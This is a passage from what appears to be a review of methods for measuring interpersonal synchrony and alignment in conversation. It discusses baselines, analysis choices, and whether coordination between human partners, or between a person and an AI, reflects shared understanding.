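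A good baseline for conversation preserves the order of turn-taking. Kruyt, de Jong and colleagues (2023) used one in *Measuring Prosodic Entrainment in Conversation* to test whether speakers matched each other's pitch from one turn to the next. They shuffled the ends of turns only with other ends, and the beginnings only with other beginnings, so that the end of one person's turn still came before the beginning of the other's. For two of their measures, they accepted a result only if no more than one of ten shuffled versions was also significant.

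### Topic and talkativeness

Partners share words partly because they are talking about the same thing. Two people who describe the same red basket to different partners will probably both say "red", "basket" and "handle". To measure the overlap that the topic alone produces, a researcher can compare a person's description with one of the same basket from another pair. Suppose 60% of the content words in the person's description also occurred in their partner's previous description, and 45% occurred in a stranger's. Only the difference of 15 percentage points could reflect the partners' interaction. If the stranger had described a different basket, the baseline would be too low, and some of the overlap caused by the topic would be counted as alignment.

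A test of whether a person picked up words from an AI partner has to compare the person's words with what the same AI model wrote in someone else's session. Otherwise, the result could reflect a difference between how people and language models describe baskets. The sessions should also use the same written instructions, because the person and the AI may both be reusing words from them.

Longer messages overlap more by chance. Suppose, as a simplification, that each speaker picks words at random from 100 suitable content words. If the previous description contained ten different words, each word in the next one has a 10% chance of being a repeat, and if it contained forty, the chance is 40%. GPT-5.2's long descriptions would therefore give its partner far more words to repeat by chance than a person's short ones would.

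### What each baseline leaves in place

The table shows five common ways to break the link between partners. The last column lists what can still raise the score of real pairs above the baseline even when neither partner influences the other.

| Baseline | How researchers make it | What it preserves | What can still look like coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point shuffling | Put one partner's measurements in random order | How often each value occurs, including how much a person talks or moves | Autocorrelation, drift, shared stimuli and tasks, imposed turns |
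| Segment shuffling | Cut one partner's recording into stretches and reorder them | Smoothness within each stretch | Drift over the session, shared stimuli and tasks, imposed turns |
| Sliding | Shift one partner's recording in time by more than any plausible reaction time | The order of events within each recording | Drift over the session, shared stimuli and tasks |
| Phase randomisation | Split a series into waves of different speeds, shift each by a random amount and add them up again | Autocorrelation | Drift over the session, shared stimuli and tasks, imposed turns |
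| Pseudo-pairs | Combine partners from different sessions | Each person's complete recording and everything that happens at the same time in all sessions | Events peculiar to one session, turns whose timing differs between sessions |

Point shuffling is the easiest baseline to beat. *Dynamic cerebral autoregulation is preserved during orthostasis and intrathoracic pressure regulation*, a study of blood flow to the brain, states that point shuffling tests the hypothesis that the measurements are independent draws from a single distribution. No heart rate or movement recording fits that description, so real data can beat the baseline just by being smooth.

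Segment shuffling keeps most of the smoothness in each partner's signal and needs only one session, so it would suit an observer who has just one recording of a person working with an AI. Ramseyer and Tschacher developed a version for single face-to-face conversations. However, shuffling also misaligns the partners' reactions to shared events, so those reactions make the real pair look more coupled than the shuffled data, even if the partners aren't responding to each other.

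Whether sliding a recording gives a fair comparison depends on how it is done. In circular shifting, whatever slides off the end of the recording comes back at the beginning. If the signal drifts, this creates a sudden jump that the original didn't have, which makes the comparison unfair. Circular shifting was one of the methods that gave false positive rates of up to 100% in Harris's simulations.

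Harris got much better results by comparing the middle of one series with earlier and later stretches of the other, without wrapping either series around. The stricter version of this test gave false positives in fewer than 3% of simulations and still detected at least 89% of the genuine relations. It assumes that at least one signal is stationary, meaning it has no consistent tendency to change between the start and end of a session. The heart rates of two people who are settling down would violate this assumption.

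Phase randomisation also reached a false positive rate of 100% on drifting signals. Even without drift, it can't rule out that people are only following the same script. *Aligned bodies, united hearts*, a study of an Islamic ritual, used it to check whether synchrony in posture and heart rate was due to the structure of the prayer. The real recordings had higher synchrony than the randomised ones on every measure. But phase randomisation scatters the times when each person changes posture, so two people who followed the same sequence of postures in separate places would also show higher synchrony than their randomised recordings.

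*Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction* (Yassen, van Peer and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with 84 pairs of students who acted as client and therapist. Their movement, skin conductance and heart rate variability were more synchronised than in the randomised data. In every conversation, the therapist opened by inviting the client to describe a problem, and a knock on the door after twelve minutes signalled that it was time to wrap up. If both students shifted in their seats at the knock, the real recordings would contain that match and the randomised ones would not. A single knock would add very little to the measured synchrony, but the fixed stages of a longer task could add much more. Pseudo-pairs would have kept such matches in the baseline, since every pair heard the knock at the same point.

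These differences affect the conclusions researchers draw. Moulder and colleagues compared point shuffling, segment shuffling, sliding and pseudo-pairs and, according to Schoenherr and colleagues, found that some baselines were more conservative than others. *Cross-Correlation- and Entropy-Based Measures of Movement Synchrony* adds that the choice of baseline strongly affected whether a given pair counted as synchronized.

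### Pseudo-pairs and events in a single session

Pseudo-pairs are the best of the five at removing a common stimulus. Suppose each partner's signal is the sum of three parts: a reaction *s* to what all sessions have in common, a reaction *e* to something that happened only in this session, and the person's own fluctuations, *a* for one partner and *b* for the other. If these parts are otherwise unrelated, the covariances (unstandardized correlations) are

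$$\text{real pairs: } \operatorname{var}(s) + \operatorname{var}(e) + \operatorname{cov}(a,b)$$

$$\text{pseudo-pairs: } \operatorname{var}(s)$$

Subtracting the pseudo-pair covariance from the real-pair covariance removes the common stimulus, *s*, but leaves var(*e*) + cov(*a*, *b*). Only cov(*a*, *b*) can come from one partner influencing the other. If *s* makes up 30% of each signal's variance, *e* makes up 10%, and the partners have no influence on each other, real pairs correlate at 0.4 and pseudo-pairs at 0.3. With enough pairs, that difference would be highly significant.

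Many events in a session affect both partners at once. A fire alarm can go off, or the connection can freeze for a minute, and both partners stop. Both also slow down when they reach a hard part of the task, which happens at different times in different sessions if each pair works at its own pace.

Harris describes a similar problem with swapping recordings between sessions. If an animal's performance and the recording quality both decline across sessions, they will be correlated even though neither affects the other. A study of pairs could show the same effect if experienced users were paired with each other and beginners with each other, because each person would resemble their real partner more than a random stranger.

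Roles also complicate the comparison between real pairs and pseudo-pairs. In Behrens's storytelling experiment, the person on the left always told the first and third stories. A pseudo-pair made of two people from the left would have two storytellers and no listener, unlike any real pair. The comparison would then partly measure the difference between telling and listening.

Of the methods Harris compares, only the pseudosession method can show causation. The experimenter controls one partner by generating its series at random, then checks whether the other partner's series follows the actual series better than it follows others drawn in the same way. This is hard to do with two people, but software could easily choose at random when a robot glances at an object. If the person's gaze followed the actual glances better than alternative sequences the software could have produced, the robot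 must have influenced the person. The test would show influence in only one direction, and the robot's glances could not respond to the person during it.

Baselines can also correct a misleading comparison between tasks. In *When research does not synchronize*, Rousis, Gistelinck and colleagues recorded the heart rates of 102 mothers and their five-year-old children in eight situations. They concluded that real pairs never had higher synchrony than pseudo-pairs or segment-shuffled data. Yet the average absolute correlation in each of the six interactive conditions differed significantly from the eyes-closed average, which could be mistaken for an effect of being together. Talking and moving change how each person's heart rate varies, and that may be enough to change the correlations that arise by chance.

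### Coupling without understanding

Even a perfect baseline would show only that at least one partner influenced the other. The person and the AI who settled on the wrong basket were coupled in this sense, since the person chose the cat basket because the AI had described it. A stranger's choices would not have matched the AI's descriptions as well, so a test against pseudo-pairs could correctly detect coupling in a round that the pair got wrong.

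The client–therapist conversations are a less extreme example. After each one, the students rated their emotional bond, meaning how much they trusted and accepted each other, and their collaboration, which included whether they had agreed on goals and tasks. Yassen and colleagues found that synchrony in movement and in one measure of skin conductance was linked to the emotional bond. They found no link between synchrony and collaboration, although synchrony was above the baseline in every signal. Ratings of agreement come closer to measuring understanding than ratings of the bond do, though they don't test it.

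### Algorithms that disagree

Besides separating synchrony from chance, researchers have to decide which aspect of synchrony to measure. Schoenherr, Paulick and colleagues (2018) applied seven algorithms to the same films of 84 patients and their therapists. The algorithms produced 16 scores, which agreed only in part. In a statistical analysis of eight of the scores, the researchers found three related facets: the strength of synchrony over the whole session, its strength during the bursts when it occurred, and how much of the time it occurred. Only some of the scores predicted whether patients had fewer interpersonal problems at the end of therapy.

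Different measures of synchrony can give opposite findings from the same data. *Cross-Correlation- and Entropy-Based Measures of Movement Synchrony* used 30 interviews, half of them with patients who had major depression. People with more depressive symptoms were less synchronized with the interviewer by two measures of how often synchrony occurred, but more synchronized by three others, including an average windowed correlation. A researcher who computed only one score could have reported either result, depending on which score they chose. Some of these results may be due to chance, because the study compared many scores on only 30 interviews.

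Measures of coordination in speech can also disagree. Kruyt and colleagues applied 12 methods to pitch in a single set of recorded conversations and found little consistency. Some methods measure how close two voices are in pitch, and others measure whether they rise and fall together. Two people can do one without the other, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. Researchers should therefore say which kind of similarity they expect to accompany understanding, and why.

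### Choosing the settings

Even with a single algorithm, researchers have to choose the window, the maximum lag, the smoothing and several other settings. Schoenherr and colleagues tested 600 combinations of these settings against human judgment in a 2019 validation study. Three raters watched 40 clips from therapy sessions, each about two minutes long, and marked any stretch in which the two people's movements seemed related. The raters disagreed on whether 11 of the clips contained any synchrony at all. The researchers chose ten clips with synchrony and ten without from the rest.

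They made three versions of this material. The artificial version replaced the therapist's movement with an exact copy of the patient's, delayed by two seconds. The isolated version kept both people's real movements during the marked stretch and set everything else to zero. The third version was the full, unedited recording. A combination did well if it found the marked stretches without flagging much of the remaining time.

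On the artificial material, where one person's movement was a perfect copy of the other's, only 76 of the 600 combinations did well. On the isolated material, two were acceptable. Agreement was also low on the full recordings, but this is harder to interpret because the algorithms may detect relations that people overlook. Still, all three raters had agreed about these clips, and they knew in general terms how the algorithms worked. If an algorithm can't find the clearest cases in an ordinary conversation, its score for the whole conversation probably measures something other than what people would recognize as synchrony.

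Having so many analysis choices makes false positives likely. If a researcher computed 16 independent scores that were unrelated to the outcome, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. Real scores overlap, which lowers this figure, but trying several windows, lags and baselines raises it. Researchers can get false positives this way without cheating. Marzoratti and Evans (2022) note that there is no standard method for studying physiological synchrony. Almost any choice is therefore easy to defend afterwards.

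Preregistration limits this freedom by committing researchers to their analysis in advance. Yassen and colleagues preregistered that, for each signal, they would use whichever of three common window lengths best separated real from randomised data. Choosing the window this way favours finding synchrony above the baseline. In their data, however, synchrony exceeded the baseline at all three lengths for every signal, and they used 60 seconds throughout. The students' ratings played no part in the choice, so the rule did not bias the later comparison with those ratings.

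A multiverse analysis runs all the reasonable combinations of settings and reports every result. Rousis and colleagues did this for the mothers and children, and their results show how much a single setting can matter. A session with a 3D puzzle differed from pseudo-pairs at the 5% level on all three scores with a 30-second window, but on none with a five-second window. Across all eight situations, 7 of 24 comparisons reached that level with the long window and 4 with the short one, but only one reached it with both. No comparison reached it against segment-shuffled data.

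Seven of 24 is more than the one or two expected if the tests were independent, but they used overlapping data. The researchers also varied the window and maximum lag between 4 and 12 seconds, and no result came close to significance after correction for the number of tests.

Poor settings can hide a real effect in a multiverse analysis. Most of Schoenherr and colleagues' 600 combinations of settings could miss coupling even in pairs who really were coupled. A negative result is convincing only if the same settings can detect known coupling, for example when the researcher mixes a delayed copy of one partner's signal into the other's.

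Settings that work for human pairs may also be wrong for a person and an AI. A maximum lag of five seconds, which is common in research on movement, would exclude every response from an AI agent that takes eight seconds to act. Raising the limit would include those responses but let in more chance matches. Researchers would need to set the limit from the agent's measured response times, before they look at how well each pair did.

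## Coordination and comprehension between two people

To find out whether coupling between two people comes with understanding, researchers need to measure understanding separately from coordination, for example with a comprehension test or the result of a joint task. Several studies of human pairs have measured both.

### Following a speaker's gaze

Richardson and Dale recorded four students talking without a script. Two talked about the sitcom *Friends* while looking at pictures of its six main characters. The other two watched a scene from *The Simpsons* in which the family goes to therapy, and then described it while looking at pictures of the family and the therapist. The researchers trimmed each recording to about a minute. Another 36 students listened to one or two of the recordings while looking at the same six pictures the speaker had seen. They then answered four yes-or-no questions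 of the form "Did the speaker say...?", so knowing the show didn't help.

The listeners' gaze best matched the speakers' at a lag of 1,650 milliseconds, which fits earlier research. Speakers look at a thing about 900 milliseconds before they name it, and listeners look at it up to 800 milliseconds after they hear the name, for a total lag of up to about 1,700 milliseconds. But only about a tenth of the speakers' looks came just before a name. When Richardson and Dale removed those looks from the analysis, the listeners' gaze still followed the speakers', so the listeners must have been responding to more than names.

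For each of 49 speaker-listener pairs, the researchers then compared the gaze match at that lag with the number of questions the listener got right. Coupling explained 14% of the variance in the answers, which corresponds to a correlation *r* of 0.37. If both variables are normally distributed, the chance that the better-coupled of two listeners is also the better comprehender is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

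or about 62%, where a coin toss would give 50%. The same formula applies to a monitor that flags the less coupled half of all listeners as the half who understood less. It would put 62% of them in the correct half.

Even this modest figure is uncertain. With 49 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the variance explained would run from about 1% to 35%. But the pairs weren't independent, since many listeners heard two recordings and there were only four speakers. If one speaker was easier to follow, that speaker's listeners would tend to match the speaker's gaze more closely and answer more questions correctly. This is plausible because, according to research summarised in *Look together*, pairs who word their references more effectively also coordinate their gaze better. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect differences between the four speakers rather than between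 listeners who understood more or less.

Richardson and Dale also picked the lag from the same data. That matters less because they chose the lag with the highest average match, not the one that best predicted the answers, and earlier research pointed to nearly the same value. Using one lag for everyone is probably a bigger problem, since it lowers the score of a listener who follows steadily but half a second faster. The score was also the raw match, without a baseline for each pair, so listeners got some credit if they happened to favour the same characters as the speaker.

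Other weaknesses would make the link look too small. Four yes-or-no questions are a crude test, since a listener who guessed every answer would have a 31% chance of getting at least three right. With a longer test, coupling might have explained more than 14%.

Richardson and Dale's listeners heard recordings, so they couldn't reply, and the speaker couldn't slow down or rephrase for them. In conversation, people fix a lot of misunderstandings by doing these things. Clark and Krych (2004) had people assemble blocks from a partner's instructions, and the builders made many more errors when the instructions were recorded. Confusion that a live partner would have cleared up within seconds may have lasted to the end of Richardson and Dale's recordings. Gaze might therefore be a better guide to comprehension in their experiment than in ordinary conversation.

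Richardson and Dale consider several reasons why coupling and comprehension might be correlated. Attentive listeners may do well on both. Looking at the right picture at the right time may also help a listener understand the words, or it may show that the listener is using the layout of the pictures to organise the information as the speaker does.

In the 2005 journal version, Richardson and Dale added a second experiment to test whether gaze itself makes a difference. Using simple visual cues to steer where listeners looked changed how quickly they answered the comprehension questions. Attentiveness alone would not easily explain this, although a cue that moves the eyes may also regain the attention of a listener whose mind has wandered. Also, the effect was on speed, and a person can answer faster without having understood more.

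### Shared knowledge in live conversation

*The Art of Conversation Is Coordination* (Richardson, Dale and Kirkham, 2007) moved from recordings to live, spontaneous dialogue and again found that the partners' gaze was coupled. According to Bownds's (2007) summary of the work, *coordinated eye movements during dialog*, the partners looked at the same scene but couldn't see each other, so they must have coordinated through speech. In a second study, pairs discussed a painting by Salvador Dalí after each person had heard a short introduction, either to the painting or to Dalí's life. Coupling was stronger when both had heard the same introduction.

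Because the researchers decided who knew what, this result shows that shared background knowledge raised coupling, whereas a correlation would leave the direction of the effect open. But two people who have just heard the same introduction to a painting might look for the same details in it regardless of their conversation. Pseudo-pairs of people who heard the same introduction but talked to different partners would show how much of the increase arose this way.

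The study shows that people with more shared knowledge look at the same things more often. An observer has to make the reverse inference, from matching gaze to shared knowledge, but gaze can also match for other reasons, such as a striking picture or a partner who points a lot.

Differences in knowledge don't necessarily show up in gaze either. In *Looking, pointing, and talking together*, Haraped, Huber and colleagues (2024) gave male psychology students half an hour of training. Some learned how to judge an animal's age from its appearance, and others learned animal trivia that only seemed relevant. Pairs with one student from each group then ranked nine pictures of animals by age. In the 18 pairs with usable recordings, the students trained to judge age talked and pointed more than their partners. The researchers had expected these students' gaze to lead as well, but the current speaker's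 gaze led regardless of training. A lag profile from such a conversation would show who was speaking, but not who had the relevant knowledge.

### Looking together and missing the difference

Coco, Dale and Keller (2018), in *Performance in a Collaborative Search Task*, varied how much partners could say to each other. Forty-eight pairs played spot-the-difference with 96 photographic scenes. The partners sat at separate screens and had to decide whether they were looking at the same scene. Half the time the scenes were identical, and the rest of the time one object was missing or moved.

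In 16 pairs, one person described the scene and the other listened in silence before deciding. In another 16, the listener could say only "yes", "no" or "uh huh", and an experimenter listened in over a baby monitor to make sure of this. The last 16 pairs could talk freely.

Gaze alignment was highest in the pairs without feedback. Their matching sequences of looks were longer than those of pairs who talked freely, and their recurrence rate was slightly, though not quite significantly, higher. In the silent-listener pairs, gaze also matched more on the trials they got wrong than on those they got right, but only by about one percentage point, on recurrence rates between 16% and 19%. The other two groups showed no reliable link between gaze alignment and accuracy.

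Coco and colleagues suggest that listeners who can't ask questions follow the speaker's description closely, looking where the speaker looks and missing whatever the speaker doesn't mention. Partners who can talk to each other can divide the scene between them and tell each other what they see.

This is compatible with the result from the TV shows, where the listeners couldn't reply either and close coupling went with better scores, because the two experiments asked listeners to do different things. Richardson and Dale's questions were about what the speaker had said, so a listener who followed closely had everything they needed. In spot-the-difference, the answer could lie in a corner of the picture that the speaker never described, so a listener could understand every word and still miss a flag that had moved. The spot-the-difference study is therefore good evidence that gaze alignment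 doesn't guarantee joint success, but weaker evidence about comprehension, because listeners could answer wrongly without misunderstanding anything.

The timescale also matters. Coco and colleagues calculated the whole-plot recurrence rate, which ignores timing, but they also counted matches within short stretches of the trials that pairs got right. On this second measure, the pairs who talked freely had the *highest* gaze alignment. These pairs may have looked at different parts of the scene over the trial as a whole, but at the same object when they wanted to compare it.

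The results also depended on how trial length was handled. The main analysis stretched or compressed all trials to the same length, because free conversations averaged about 23 seconds and trials without feedback about 14. When trials kept their original lengths, gaze matched more on correct trials across the three groups combined, but the reversed pattern in the pairs without feedback became stronger.

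The ability to interact seems to have the opposite effect on words. In Boncz's experiments on joint storytelling, interaction made partners more similar in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. The timing of their speech depended instead on whether they had the same goals. So a pair who can talk freely may well align more in what they say and less in where they look, and a single score that averaged the two would hide both changes.

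### Which words partners need to share

*Coming to Terms* (Fusaroli, Bahrami and colleagues, 2012) studied sixteen Danish-speaking pairs who had to agree on what they had seen. Partners watched two displays of six striped patches, each for less than a tenth of a second. One of the twelve patches had a slightly stronger contrast, and each person privately chose the display that contained it. If their choices differed, they talked until they agreed on one. The researchers measured the pair's sensitivity to small differences in contrast and divided it by that of its better member. A ratio above 1 meant the pair gained from working together.

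Partners generally picked up each other's way of speaking, but this overall alignment didn't improve their performance. Performance did correlate strongly with alignment of task-relevant vocabulary. This makes sense because the partners had to work out which of them was more likely to be right, and sharing words for degrees of confidence helps with that in a way that sharing a habit of saying "okay" doesn't. Coco and colleagues cite the study as showing that indiscriminate alignment *lowers* performance, but the original claim was only that it had no positive effect.

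Which words are relevant probably depends on the task too. Aina (2017) describes an experiment by Nenkova and colleagues in which partners in a referential game did better when they reused each other's high-frequency words, which are hardly specialised vocabulary.

Fusaroli and Tylén later analysed the same 16 pairs to compare the alignment and synergy theories, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. They looked for repeated sequences in the pairs' words, pitch, and patterns of speech and pauses, then calculated the sequences' average length and how much their lengths varied. To measure alignment, they used sequences that one partner repeated from the other. To measure synergy, they treated the whole conversation as a single text, regardless of speaker. To measure self-consistency, they used only the better-performing partner's speech.

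The table shows how much of the variation in the pairs' performance each approach explained, corrected for the number of predictors. A value below zero means the predictors explained less than random ones would on average.

| Approach | Words | Pitch | Speech and pauses | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.12 | 0.30 |
| Synergy | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Self-consistency | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.34 |

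Synergy was a better predictor than alignment for words and pauses, and an equally good one for pitch. For words and pitch, the best single predictor was how much the repeated sequences varied in length. Good pairs reused earlier phrases but adapted them, sometimes repeating a whole expression and sometimes only a word.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the alignment theory, though. A text that ignores who is speaking contains every repetition in the conversation, including those one partner picked up from the other, so the synergy score partly measures alignment. The score may also do better simply because it uses more of the data.

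The sample is also very small for so many predictors. In a final analysis, Fusaroli and Tylén used an algorithm to select from all 18 predictors. The three it selected, all from the synergy approach, together explained 92% of the variation. This is weak evidence, because any 15 unrelated predictors would fit the results of 16 pairs perfectly. The problem is less extreme for the result that combines all three kinds of behaviour, which used six predictors, but that result still needs a larger sample.

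Fusaroli (2013) links another measure, complexity matching between the partners' speech signals, to collective performance. This makes it harder to tell which property of a good conversation matters, because pairs that work well together probably differ from poor ones in many ways.

### Sentence structure in the Map Task

The Map Task provides a much larger sample of 128 dialogues, in which one person describes a route on a map of an imaginary landscape and the other tries to draw it. Their maps differ slightly, so neither person can assume that the other's map shows the same landmarks. The area between the described route and the drawn one measures how badly the pair did.

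Reitter and Moore (2007), in *Predicting Success in Dialogue*, trained a statistical model to predict this area from how often the speakers repeated words, strings of characters and grammatical constructions. They tested it on dialogues held out from training. The gaze correlations and the synergy analysis lacked this precaution. The model explained 17% of the variance in success. Dialogue length alone explained 9%, so the repetition counts added about eight percentage points.

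Using only the first five minutes of each conversation, the model still explained 14%. Gaze coupling explained about as much in Richardson and Dale's experiment, but here the model made its prediction well before the end of conversations that lasted around half an hour. Reitter and Moore had call centres in mind, where a system could transfer a caller to a human operator if the conversation seemed to be going badly, though at this level of accuracy it would also transfer many satisfied callers.

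They then looked at two kinds of grammatical repetition separately. Short-term priming, which fades within seconds, was clearly present in the dialogues but no stronger in successful ones. This is a problem for the interactive alignment theory if automatic priming of this kind is supposed to produce shared situation models.

Long-term adaptation lasts minutes. To measure it, Reitter and Moore checked whether constructions from the first half of a dialogue reappeared in the second half. They left out ten seconds in the middle to exclude short-term priming. As a baseline, they combined halves of unrelated dialogues. Constructions reappeared more often within a real dialogue, and the effect was stronger in pairs of speakers whose routes were closer together.

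Success probably didn't cause the adaptation, because nobody told the pairs how well they were doing. But as with lexical overlap, a speaker can raise the score just by being consistent, and someone who gives directions in the same clear format for half an hour might also be easy to follow.

In *Temporal effects of alignment in text-based, task-oriented discourse*, Foltz, Gaspers and colleagues ran a similar experiment with typed messages and got a different result. They found alignment in both words and sentence structure, but only word alignment increased over the conversation and was associated with faster task completion. The Map Task measured accuracy and this experiment measured speed, so the results could both be right. Together, they make it hard to say in advance which level of language an observer should watch.

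### When more is better

These studies support the second premise, that coupling tracks understanding in human pairs, but only under certain conditions. Following a speaker's gaze helps a listener who will have to report what the speaker said, but in a search it can make both people overlook the same thing. Partners who need to compare their confidence benefit from a common vocabulary for confidence, but not from general similarity. An observer needs to know what the task demands to tell whether a rising score is a good or bad sign.

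In some tasks, both too little and too much alignment may do harm. Coco and colleagues cite a study by Wu and Keysar in which excessively aligned pairs made more mistakes when matching abstract figures. They also cite a study by Ireland and Henderson in which negotiators who matched each other's language style more closely were more engaged but less likely to negotiate successfully. One reason may be that an expression that worked well can become a poor choice when the situation changes. Castillo's *Interaction promotes adaptation* describes dialogue as a balance between reusing established expressions and abandoning them for better ones.

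An optimum would also explain why studies disagree, even if all their results are correct. If performance is best at a medium level of alignment, a sample of pairs who mostly align too little would show a positive correlation between alignment and performance, a sample of pairs who mostly align too much would show a negative one, and a sample that covers both sides could show none.

In the Map Task, adaptation declined as the routes got further apart, but it rose again in some of the least successful dialogues. Reitter and Moore suggest that these pairs may have noticed that something was wrong and tried a new strategy, or that they aligned too much. If the pattern is real, a high score could come from a pair that is doing very well or one that is completely lost, which would make the score harder to use for monitoring.

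For a particular task, an observer could deal with some of this by measuring coordination in pairs whose understanding is known and using the results to interpret later scores. That would be more defensible than treating coordination as a general sign of understanding. But even a well-calibrated measure would give the wrong result for two kinds of pair.

### Two people who make the same mistake

Suppose one of the speakers had misremembered the *Simpsons* scene and blamed the wrong character for starting an argument. A listener who followed every look and every word would be closely coupled to the speaker. The listener would also get full marks, because the questions were about what the speaker said, not what happened in the scene. The listener would have understood the speaker well, but the two wouldn't share an understanding of the events, because both would hold the same false belief about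 them. If they had to act on that belief together, they would fail.

Refining the statistics cannot solve this problem, because a coordination measure uses only the partners' behaviour. If the correct answer changed and the partners behaved as before, the score would be the same. The measure can therefore at best detect that two people's beliefs are compatible. It cannot detect whether those beliefs are correct, because that depends on something outside the interaction.

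In the contrast task, partners who chose the same display moved straight on to the next trial, so they never discussed the mistakes they shared. If each partner is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on the right answer in 56% of trials and on the wrong one in 6%, so one in ten agreements is a shared mistake. On harder trials, where each is right only 60% of the time, the proportion is almost one in three. Both partners look at the same display, so their mistakes probably aren't independent, which would make these proportions higher.

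A shared mistake may become visible later if it has consequences. Two people who have both misread a recipe will start discussing what went wrong when the cake doesn't rise. In the Map Task, however, some followers passed a landmark on the wrong side and the pair never noticed. Their beliefs about the route were incompatible, but nothing happened on either map to reveal the mismatch.

### Two experts who hardly interact

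The opposite error occurs when people understand each other so well that they have little left to say. Fusaroli and Tylén quote one of their more successful pairs. In the 44th exchange, both partners say they don't know, compare what they saw and where, and still don't reach a confident decision. By the 73rd, one says "up in the left corner", the other says "yes", and the exchange ends.

Those two turns share no words, and they are too short for any analysis of repeated sequences. An observer who started watching at the 70th exchange would see two people who barely react to each other. Fusaroli and Tylén avoided this problem because they recorded the pair from the start, including the long discussions in which the routine took shape.

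Experts who were trained separately may never have had such discussions. Two experienced cooks sharing a kitchen for the first time might work a whole evening almost without speaking, because both know how a kitchen runs. Their actions fit together, and a measure of coordination might detect that. But if a researcher paired each cook's recording with one from a similar kitchen across town, the actions might fit together almost as well, so a pseudo-pair baseline would remove most of the score. This is correct for a test of coupling, since the cooks had little influence on each other, but it fails as a test of understanding because it subtracts the knowledge that lets them work together.

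A low score can therefore mean that two people have lost track of each other or that they have no need to check. The difference might show when something unexpected happens, such as an order coming back or a burner failing. Cooks who understand each other would rearrange the work, while those who had only been following the same routine might both reach for the same pan.

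## How well the human findings replicate

Most of the evidence linking coordination to understanding in human pairs comes from single experiments with a few dozen people, so its strength depends on whether other researchers get the same results. The first experimental tests of a claim about synchrony, in 1978, found little synchrony beyond chance and started a dispute over what to count.

### The early dispute

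In the 1960s, W. S. Condon and W. D. Ogston filmed conversations at 24 or 48 frames a second and marked each frame in which a body part started to move, stopped or changed direction. They reported that a speaker's body parts make these changes together, in time with the sounds of speech, and that the listener's movements change on the same frames. Condon regarded this as a basic property of all normal interaction. Adam Kendon found similar patterns in a film of an English pub and suggested that people who move in time with someone show that they are paying attention.

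J. J. McDowall filmed a discussion among six people and marked the movements of 18 parts of each person's body over 1,000 frames, or about 42 seconds. Two people counted as synchronous when each had at least one change in movement within the same three frames. Synchrony rarely occurred more often than expected by chance, and friends were no more synchronous than strangers.

Gatewood and Rosenwein (1981), in *Interactional Synchrony*, objected that McDowall had tested a different claim from Condon's. Condon's synchrony was between clusters of body parts, whereas McDowall accepted any single change, so changes in one person's elbow and another's foot were enough. McDowall also left out speech, which Condon and Kendon both thought essential.

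The objection about clusters is serious. If each of 18 body parts changes independently in 5% of the three-frame units, a person has at least one change in 1 − 0.95^18, or 60%, of the units. Two unrelated people would then both have a change in 36% of the units. A few moments when whole clusters lined up would hardly alter that figure.

But Condon never specified how many body parts had to change together, and an analyst who decides this case by case can easily find boundaries that match. He and Ogston said they had fully analysed 50 films, yet they published only fragments. Gatewood and Rosenwein concluded that nobody had properly tested the phenomenon.

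Software later let researchers measure movement without judging each frame by eye. In *Nonverbal synchrony of head- and body-movement in psychotherapy*, Ramseyer and Tschacher (2014) compared each therapy session with 100 shuffled versions of itself, citing the old dispute as their reason.

### Three separate questions

The dispute was only about whether coordination exceeds chance. A measure can pass that test and still be unrelated to anything the partners achieve. Even if it correlates with an outcome in one sample, it may not predict that outcome in new pairs, which an observer would need it to do. The table gives a rough grade for each question. "Open" means that the studies behind the other grades don't answer that question.

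| Measure | Exceeds chance | Correlates with an outcome | Predicts the outcome in new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Well supported in conversation | Mixed, and the direction depends on the task | Open |
| Wording | Supported, but by a small margin in ordinary talk | Fairly well supported in joint tasks | Some support |
| Sentence structure | Only in some kinds of conversation | Mixed | Some support |
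| Movement | Well supported | Mixed, and mostly for liking or therapy results | Open |
| Physiology | Mixed, and small where present | Mixed | Open |
| Brain activity | Higher during cooperation than in other conditions | Unclear | Open |

### Gaze

Richardson and Dale found that listeners' gaze was coupled with that of recorded speakers, and with Kirkham they later found coupled gaze in live conversation. The link between coupling and comprehension is less well established. In the original study, coupling explained 14% of the variance in listeners' answers to a comprehension test. The live experiments varied what the partners knew, and Coco and colleagues' search task measured whether pairs spotted a difference between two pictures. Neither repeated the comprehension test, so neither is a close replication of that finding. The search task does show that closer coupling can go with worse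 performance when the goal is different.

Gaze has also been studied in students who learn together. *Studying Alignment in a Collaborative Learning Activity via Automatic Methods* (Norman, Dinkar and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies that link gaze and other nonverbal behaviour to the quality of the interaction. These studies support the idea that gaze carries information about collaboration, but two students can collaborate smoothly while both misunderstand the material.

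### Wording and sentence structure

The theory of interactive alignment predicts that people will reuse each other's sentence structures in any conversation. In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) tested this on two collections of everyday British conversation, one with 92 speakers and 6,616 turns, the other with 2,020 speakers and 95,169 turns. They scored each turn on how much of its grammatical structure it shared with each of the five turns before it, from 0 for nothing to 1 for a verbatim repeat. For the baseline, they replaced the partner's turns with random turns from other conversations.

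Repeating words also repeats some of their grammar, so the researchers adjusted for word repetition. After this adjustment, speakers shared *less* structure with their partner's previous turn than with a random one. The difference was 0.024 in the smaller collection and 0.011 in the larger, and it largely disappeared within three turns. Speakers also didn't repeat their own structures more than expected by chance. In the larger collection, about 9% of words matched across turns, only three percentage points more than in the random pairings.

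The adjustment may have been too strict, because priming is stronger when a verb is repeated, so removing the effect of words may also remove some real priming. Still, divergence makes sense in conversation, because a good reply usually does something different from the turn before it. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker mentions that it is Eileen's anniversary and the other replies "Oh bugger Eileen!", which repeats the name in a different construction.

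Healey and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Reitter and colleagues, in which partners repeated each other's grammatical structures more often than chance when one described a route to the other, but less often than chance in telephone conversations about set topics. The Map Task results on grammatical adaptation may therefore hold for people giving directions but not for people chatting.

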